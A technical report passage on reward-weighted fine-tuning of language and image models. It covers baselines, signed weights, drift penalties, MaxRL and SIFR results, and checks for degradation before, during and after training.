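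This advice seems to contradict the TOPR results. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline equal to the average reward gives correct and wrong answers equal total weight. The finding by Arnal and colleagues therefore means that training is safe only when correct answers have more than half of the weight, but TOPR worked best when they had 10% to 20%. This is probably because TOPR reduces the push against a bad answer as the model becomes less likely to produce it, so it can start with a much stronger push.

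### A lower baseline as pessimism

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give another reason to lower the baseline. They first ask when an off-policy update would leave an ideal model unchanged. Without a KL penalty, the update must use importance ratios for whole answers, which become extremely noisy when the answers are long. A KL penalty makes a second option possible.

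In this report's first example, the base model gave three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards were 1, 2 and 3. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the ideal probabilities are 18%, 29% and 53%. Subtracting log(ideal probability / base probability) from each reward gives 2.03 for all three answers. If the baseline is the average of these penalised rewards, every weight is zero, so a model that has reached the ideal probabilities doesn't change, whichever distribution the samples came from.

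The guarantee that Cao and colleagues prove for this approach requires data that cover everything the model might learn to do. Otherwise, the model may overestimate answers that the data barely cover. Lowering the baseline by a small amount δ adds δ times an imitation loss, which keeps the model near the data. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to maximising reward while an opponent picks the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this principle pessimism. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the behaviour that the trained model has to match.

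In their analysis, δ shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so quadrupling the prompts would halve it. The result is theoretical and depends on the KL penalty, so it does not directly apply to the unpenalised version that Arnal and colleagues tested.

### Balancing successes and failures

The balance between positive and negative weights can also matter when samples are fresh. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) varied it in reasoning models with 7 to 35 billion parameters by dividing every negative weight by a number δ (unrelated to the δ above). A δ of 1 gives successes and failures equal total weight, a smaller δ gives failures more weight, and a very large δ turns the method into repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

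Entropy collapsed when training emphasised successes and became inflated when it emphasised failures. Penalising a token shifts probability mainly to the likelier alternatives, so very unlikely tokens should get almost none of it. But Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales each parameter's step, so tokens the model never samples can move as much as plausible ones. This could help explain the garbled text that models produced in earlier experiments after training only on wrong answers.

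Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with equal total weight on successes and failures, and emphasising failures only if entropy collapses. They weighted failures two to three times as heavily as this balanced setting in their seven-billion-parameter runs, and 1.25 times as heavily for the 32-billion-parameter model. Across their runs, higher entropy was associated with less varied solutions, so entropy alone is not a reliable sign that negative weights have preserved variety.

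### Why a negative squared error has no minimum

Signed weights cause a similar problem in image models. Suppose two finished images, equally likely, could lie behind the same noisy one, and a flow-matching model has to predict a single velocity for it. A velocity of 1 leads to a good image and a velocity of 0 to a bad one. For a prediction v, the weighted loss is

½ · w_good · (v − 1)² + ½ · w_bad · v².

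The coefficient of v² is the average weight, m = (w_good + w_bad)/2. If m is positive, the loss is a U-shaped curve with its minimum at v = w_good / (w_good + w_bad). If m is negative, the curve is an upside-down U, and the loss keeps falling as the prediction grows. If m is zero, the loss is a straight line, which also has no minimum.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this result in *SIFR*. They then add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, λ · (v − v_ref)², which raises the coefficient of v² from m to m + λ. The table shows the best prediction with and without this penalty when λ = 1 and v_ref = 0.5.

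| Good weight | Bad weight | Average weight m | Best v, no penalty | Best v, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | None | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 | None | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | None | None |

A modest negative weight on a bad image moves the prediction past the good image and away from the bad one, which positive weights cannot do. As the average weight approaches zero, the best prediction grows without limit, and the penalty brings it back within range.

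Averages near or below zero are normal in this kind of training because advantages average zero across all images. If m is positive for some noisy images, it must be negative for others.

The penalty has to be strongest near the end of denoising, when only one finished image is still possible. If that image has a weight of −2, λ must be above 2 for the loss to have a single minimum there. If λ is large enough everywhere, the advantage A plus λ is never negative. Liao and colleagues show that the ideal result is then the same as for ordinary reward weighting with weights of A + λ, provided that the reference model's predictions match the images it generates. In that case, negative weights affect only how training reaches its target.

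### One loss with different penalties

Several recent methods for image models look different but lead to nearly the same update. DiffusionNFT, for example, uses only positive squared errors. It trains the model's prediction to match good images, and trains the reflection of that prediction across the reference model's prediction to match bad ones. Moving the reflected prediction towards a bad image moves the model's own prediction away from it.

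Liao and colleagues rewrote six methods as a weighted denoising loss plus penalties on drift. In the table, t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished image, and the Greek letters are settings. The moving reference is an average of recent versions of the model.

| Method | Weight on the denoising loss | Penalty towards moving reference | Penalty towards fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORW-CFM-W2 | exp(τr) | None | α |
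| Advantage Weighted Matching | (1 − t)A | β(1 − t) | None |
| DiffusionNFT | βA | β(β − A) | None |
| RAM | ηA | −ηA | 1 |
| AdvantageFlow | (1 − t)²A | (1 − t)²γ | (1 − t)²λ |
| FlowAWR | A | 1 − A | None |
| SIFR | A | λ, adjusted during training | None by default |

ORW-CFM-W2, the flow-matching method discussed earlier, is the only one that keeps every weight positive. The others use signed weights.

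The loss has a minimum if the coefficients in its row add up to a positive number. They add up to β² for DiffusionNFT and to 1 for RAM and FlowAWR, so the negative part always cancels. For Advantage Weighted Matching the sum is (1 − t)(A + β), which is negative for any image whose advantage is below −β, so that method depends more on small steps and fresh samples.

SIFR lets the developer set a limit on drift. During training, λ rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when the model stays below it.

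### Results on image models

Liao and colleagues compared SIFR with DiffusionNFT and RAM on three models with 2.5, 9 and 64 billion parameters. The table shows scores on 1,170 new prompts after 500 rounds of training with PickScore as the only reward. HPSv3 is another model of human preferences.

| Model | Measure | Base model | DiffusionNFT | RAM | SIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 21.87 | 23.07 | 23.64 | 24.39 |
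| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv3 | 10.86 | 11.65 | 12.94 | 12.90 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP score | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.269 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | PickScore | 22.12 | 23.28 | 23.55 | 24.76 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | HPSv3 | 11.90 | 13.72 | 13.31 | 13.92 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | CLIP score | 0.295 | 0.287 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Cosmos 3 Super Text2Image | PickScore | 22.44 | 23.37 | 23.85 | 24.32 |
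| Cosmos 3 Super Text2Image | HPSv3 | 11.17 | 11.99 | 12.76 | 12.96 |
| Cosmos 3 Super Text2Image | CLIP score | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.286 | 0.287 |

All three methods improved on the base model in both the trained reward and HPSv3, and SIFR had the highest PickScore each time. But every trained model had a lower CLIP score than its base, so signed weights did not prevent a decline in something the reward didn't measure. When the reward included the CLIP score, SIFR raised that score on the two smaller models and left it unchanged on the largest. All of these measures score images one at a time, so they don't show whether the models' images became less varied.

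With longer training on the largest model, DiffusionNFT and RAM levelled off, while SIFR passed their best PickScore in about a quarter of the rounds and kept improving. But signed weights with a penalty can still fail. RAM collapsed on FLUX.2 Klein some time after round 300 when trained on several rewards at once.

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, AWM, with Flow-GRPO, which, like DDPO, uses the probabilities of individual denoising steps. AWM and Flow-GRPO both use signed weights, so the comparison mainly tests the denoising loss. The table shows the GPU hours each method needed to reach about the same score, and AWM's score is at least as high as Flow-GRPO's in every row. The text-rendering reward measures how accurately an image shows the requested words.

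| Model | Reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Text rendering | 415.9 | 21.8 | 19 times |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 956.1 | 27.6 | 35 times |
| FLUX | Text rendering | 343.6 | 40.3 | 8.5 times |
| FLUX | PickScore | 339.2 | 49.8 | 6.8 times |

Noise partly explains the speed-up. DDPO-style training in effect learns from the slightly less noisy image at the next step, while the ordinary denoising loss learns from the finished image. Xue and colleagues prove that both have the same ideal result but that the DDPO-style target is noisier. Their formula gives that target at least three times the variance halfway through denoising, when each step covers 5% of the schedule. AWM also generated its training images without guidance and can use faster samplers, so the loss may not account for the whole speed-up.

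DDPO clearly beat reward-weighted training in the 2023 experiments, but AWM keeps the denoising loss and beats a newer DDPO-style method. This suggests that the denoising loss can work well when weights can be negative as well as positive and the developer limits how far the model drifts.

### Signed weights or limited drift?

Liao and colleagues partly separated these two causes by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. When they replaced every negative weight with zero, the model collapsed with or without the drift penalty. When they kept the negative weights, it trained stably with the penalty and collapsed without it. Stable training therefore required both negative weights and the penalty in this experiment, which covered only one model and one reward.

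Replacing negative weights with zero both removes the information about which below-average images are worst and makes the average weight positive, so the model on balance imitates its own images. The experiments with equal weights showed that such imitation can ruin a model even without a reward. Signed weights that average zero largely avoid this imitation.

A clearer test would keep the drift limit fixed and add a growing constant to every advantage until no weight is negative. This would preserve the differences between images while increasing self-imitation. If the model got steadily worse as the constant grew, self-imitation would be the likely cause. If it stayed stable but still collapsed when negative weights were set to zero, the lost information about bad images would matter more.

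The test should also compare a moving reference with a fixed one. SIFR's reference changes with the model, so small changes can add up to a large one. ORW-CFM-W2 penalises drift from the original base model, which may explain why it worked with positive weights alone.

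## When does reward-weighted fine-tuning work, and how can degradation be spotted?

Reward weighting has worked best on tasks where software can check each answer. The strongest results there come from MaxRL, which starts from filtering and changes how much each prompt counts. Its practical version also gives wrong answers a negative weight.

### MaxRL averages over the successes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average across prompts of p, the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) proposes maximising the average of log p instead, as supervised learning does. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, so hard prompts, where p is small, get more weight.

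Calculating p directly is impractical because many different solutions can reach the right answer, but sampling gives an estimate. If m(z) is the probability that the model writes solution z, then

∇p = E[ 1[z is correct] · ∇log m(z) ].

Dividing by p turns this into an average over correct solutions only:

∇log p = E[ ∇log m(z) | z is correct ].

MaxRL samples N solutions to a prompt, discards the wrong ones and averages the gradients of the K that remain. If K is zero, it skips the prompt. Plain filtering adds up the same gradients but divides by N instead of K.

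Skipping prompts changes the objective slightly. At least one of the N samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the expected update is

[1 − (1 − p)^N] · ∇p/p = Σ (1/k) · ∇pass@k, for k from 1 to N.

The two sides match because the gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p, and the powers of 1 − p form a geometric series. With N = 1, this is ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@1. Each extra sample adds another pass@k term, which brings the sum closer to the gradient of log p. More samples therefore improve the objective and also reduce noise.

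The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies ∇p for a prompt.

| Current success rate | Plain filtering | GRPO | MaxRL, N = 16 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its scaling factor rises again on prompts the model almost always solves. The researchers suspect that this contributes to the drop in pass@k but did not test it separately.

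When K is small, the estimate is noisy. MaxRL reduces the noise by subtracting the average gradient over all N samples, which is zero in expectation. Each sample's weight becomes

r/K − 1/N,

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong answers get a weight of −1/N. If every answer is correct, all the weights are zero, so the model doesn't keep reinforcing whichever correct answers it happened to sample. The subtraction lowered the noise in every setting the researchers measured, mostly when N was small. But it also means that MaxRL's results don't show how well positive weights would work alone.

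### A batch of eight samples

Suppose a model answers two prompts four times each. It gets three answers right on the easy prompt and one on the hard prompt.

| Answers | Plain filtering | Divided by successes | With the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, correct (three) | 1 | 0.33 | +0.08 |
| Easy prompt, wrong (one) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Hard prompt, correct (one) | 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Hard prompt, wrong (three) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

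Plain filtering gives the easy prompt 75% of the weight, while dividing by the number of successes gives each prompt 50%. The weighting would not matter with ideal training, because both methods have the same target for each prompt, but in real training it determines which prompts the model improves on first.

But the division also lowers the effective sample size (ESS) from 4 to 3 and puts half of the weight on the single correct answer to the hard prompt. Zheng (2026) analyses this problem theoretically in *RL2ML*. When one answer in 32 is correct, plain filtering multiplies that answer's gradient by 1/32, while MaxRL uses the gradient at full strength, even though the answer may be unrepresentative. Zheng shows that a weighting between the two can be better, depending on the evaluation measure and the noise.

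Checker mistakes make this worse. If a model solves a prompt 1% of the time and the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, about two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Plain filtering limits the harm because such a prompt yields few accepted answers and so has little influence, but dividing by the number of successes removes that protection.

### MaxRL's results

The experiments used small models trained on mazes and school arithmetic (GSM8K), with fresh samples for every update and no KL penalty. PKPO, one of the comparison methods, trains directly on pass@16.

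| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 51.6% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, the model trained for up to 50 passes over the same problems. Every method raised pass@1 above the base model's, but pass@k fell sharply under GRPO and RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by anything. MaxRL stayed above the base model on pass@k for much of training. It learned more slowly at first and overtook the others after about 30 passes.

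The researchers also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They evaluated both models on four tests, and MaxRL had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight cases. MaxRL also improved accuracy when there was no checker to pick out the right answer. When the larger model chose its most common answer from 4,096 attempts on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy was 14% with MaxRL and 7% with both GRPO and the base model.

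MaxRL's result on AIME 2025 is also weaker than it looks. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the MaxRL model solved 27 of the 30 problems, while the base model and the GRPO model each solved 23. MaxRL solved three problems that neither of the other models did, but only 15 of its 12,288 attempts at them were correct. That 0.12% success rate is barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing a whole number between 0 and 999.

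### Inverse pass rates without negative weights

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division but leaves out the subtraction. A correct answer's weight is 1 divided by the share of sampled answers that were correct, and a wrong answer's weight is zero. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 4. This is reward-weighted likelihood in the strict sense, so the same training code can handle these samples and ordinary text. The samples come from a recent copy of the model, so they are slightly stale.

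In one experiment, researchers trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and replaced up to 5% of the training tokens with text similar to its earlier training data. Mathematical accuracy stayed about the same, and pass@16 was highest with the most text. Every mixture that included this text also made the model better than the base model at predicting unseen text of the same kind. Training on the text first and then on the mathematics made it worse than the base model at those predictions.

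A KL penalty did not achieve the same combination. Stronger penalties better protected the model's text predictions, but the strongest substantially reduced its mathematical accuracy and pass@16. Mixing in text also had a drawback, as coding accuracy fell when the proportion of text rose. Stopping the mixing halfway through training recovered some of that accuracy but lost some of the improvement in text prediction.

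Song and colleagues also compared inverse-pass-rate weights with plain ones while keeping 2% text in the mixture. Inverse weights gave higher pass@16 on mathematics, but plain weights gave higher single-attempt accuracy, better text predictions and higher scores on two sets of science questions. Dividing by the pass rate seems to trade some single-attempt accuracy for coverage, at least in this setting.

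### Short conversations

In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested reward weighting on conversations of a few turns. GPT-4o scored each conversation for qualities such as accuracy, reasoning and teaching value, and its overall score was the reward. They trained in a single pass over a fixed set of conversations, using linear weights. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring conversations, for models that reasoned before answering. CoSQL tests database queries.

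| Dataset | Measure | Base model | Filtered | Linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Accuracy | 37.7% | 69.9% | 78.9% |
| ARC | Judge's score | 6.47 | 6.67 | 7.12 |
| SciQA | Accuracy | 49.6% | 81.9% | 91.6% |
| SciQA | Judge's score | 7.00 | 7.08 | 7.64 |
| MMLU | Accuracy | 27.7% | 60.0% | 71.0% |
| MMLU | Judge's score | 5.87 | 5.34 | 5.59 |
| CoSQL | Accuracy | 20.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% |
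| CoSQL | Judge's score | 5.65 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

Linear weights beat filtering on accuracy in all four cases. Two DPO-style methods also raised accuracy, but their judge scores were lower than the base model's on all six datasets tested in this mode.

On CoSQL, linear weighting lowered the model's score on the reward it was trained for by 0.74, even though accuracy more than tripled. That drop is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop on MMLU is only about one standard error. Oddly, the accuracy component of the judge's score also fell on CoSQL, from 6.17 to 5.52.

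The weights alone probably don't explain the accuracy gains either. If the training conversations came from the base model, raising MMLU accuracy from 28% to 71% would require correct conversations to have more than six times the average weight of wrong ones. The judge's average score was 5.87, so the correct ones would need to average about 15, on what appears to be a ten-point scale. Some of the gain may come from answers being in a format the grading software could read. The comparison doesn't include training on the same conversations with equal weights, which would help settle this.

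A second version standardised the rewards within each prompt, which made some weights negative. It had the highest accuracy in seven of 12 experiments. The gap between the two versions was smaller than expected, possibly because the optimiser adjusts to the size of the gradients, which reduces the effect of differences in reward scale.

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the image method of the same name, also trains on a fixed set of conversations, in which the model retries a problem after being told its answer is wrong. It samples several conversations per problem from the original model, weights them exponentially by reward and divides each weight by the average for that problem. Mu, Lin and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds reinforcement learning with fresh conversations.

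If every attempt at a problem fails with the same reward, their normalisation gives each attempt a weight of 1, so the model is trained on its failures. MaxRL skips such problems.

### Which conditions explain success?

Dividing by each prompt's successes has the most direct support. On GSM8K, MaxRL differed from RLOO only in using this division, and only RLOO caused a lasting drop in pass@k. But both methods used negative weights and a reliable checker. MaxRL's extension to graded rewards divides by the average reward, so, like linear weighting, it depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. The extension beat GRPO in a maze task with graded rewards, but the MaxRL paper reports no tests of it on language models.

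The evidence on fresh samples is mixed. Repeated rounds helped Singh and colleagues, and Arnal and colleagues saw training collapse on stale samples when the baseline was too high. But fixed data worked in much of the conversation research, and image models lost variety even with fresh samples. Fresh samples may matter more in long training runs, since the model has less chance to move away from its data in a single pass.

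Experiments by Snell and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues showed that reward reliability matters. It is less clear that reliable rewards explain why fine-tuning has worked better in mathematics than in image generation, because the two fields also differ in their models, losses and sampling methods.

Limits on drift, including Fan and colleagues' Wasserstein penalty and Song and colleagues' text mixtures, helped in several controlled tests. But MaxRL worked without a penalty, so an explicit limit isn't always necessary. None of these studies varied all four conditions together, so they don't show which combinations are safe.

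### Checks before training

A developer can find many problems by looking at the weighted examples before training on them. The first things to check are the ESS, for the whole dataset and for each prompt, and the largest share of weight held by one example. If 1,000 examples have an ESS of 20, a smaller β or several gentler rounds would be safer. Prompts with only one accepted answer are also worth checking by hand, especially if the weights are normalised per prompt.

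The next check is whether the weighted average reward of the examples is higher than the base model's average reward on the same prompts. Weighted averages of other properties, such as length or the rate of factual errors, predict how those properties will change.

Best-of-n sampling from the base model tests the reward. The developer generates, say, 16 outputs per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and asks people to compare it with a randomly chosen output. If they don't prefer the high-reward output, the reward needs fixing before training begins.

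It also helps to train a small copy of the model with every reward weight set to 1. If this copy gets worse too, the cause is probably the data, the loss or the training settings, not the reward.

### Checks during training

Besides the average reward, the developer should track pass@k on held-out prompts. If c of n sampled answers are correct, an unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

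where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers out of 16, the estimate for pass@8 is 77%. Putting 2/16 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 66%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

Entropy takes less compute to track and can give an early warning, but Decugis and colleagues found that high entropy doesn't guarantee varied solutions. The spread of success rates across prompts is more informative. In the MaxRL paper's GSM8K experiment, GRPO and RLOO pushed most prompts towards either 0% or 100%, while MaxRL kept many in between, where the model can still learn from them.

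Drift needs to be measured in both directions, because the usual KL penalty, calculated on the trained model's samples, is less sensitive to lost outputs than the KL divergence in the other direction, calculated on saved samples from the base model. For example, if one kind of answer falls from 10% of outputs to 0.1% and everything else keeps its proportions, the KL on the trained model's samples rises to only 0.10, while the KL on the base model's samples rises to 0.37.

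### Checks after training

The final comparison with the base model should cover the trained reward on new prompts, scores from a second reward model or judge, and some unrelated skills. Both models need the same prompts, sampling temperature and length limit.

People should also compare the two models' outputs without knowing which model produced them. With 200 independent comparisons and no ties, the margin of error around a 50% win rate is about seven percentage points, so a 54% win rate would not be clear evidence of improvement.

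Best-of-n sampling is a harder baseline to beat than a single output from the base model. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of four outputs scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence from the base model is log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. A fine-tuned model does worse than best-of-four if it has a higher KL divergence and a smaller reward gain. A model that matches best-of-four can still be useful because it generates one output per prompt instead of four.
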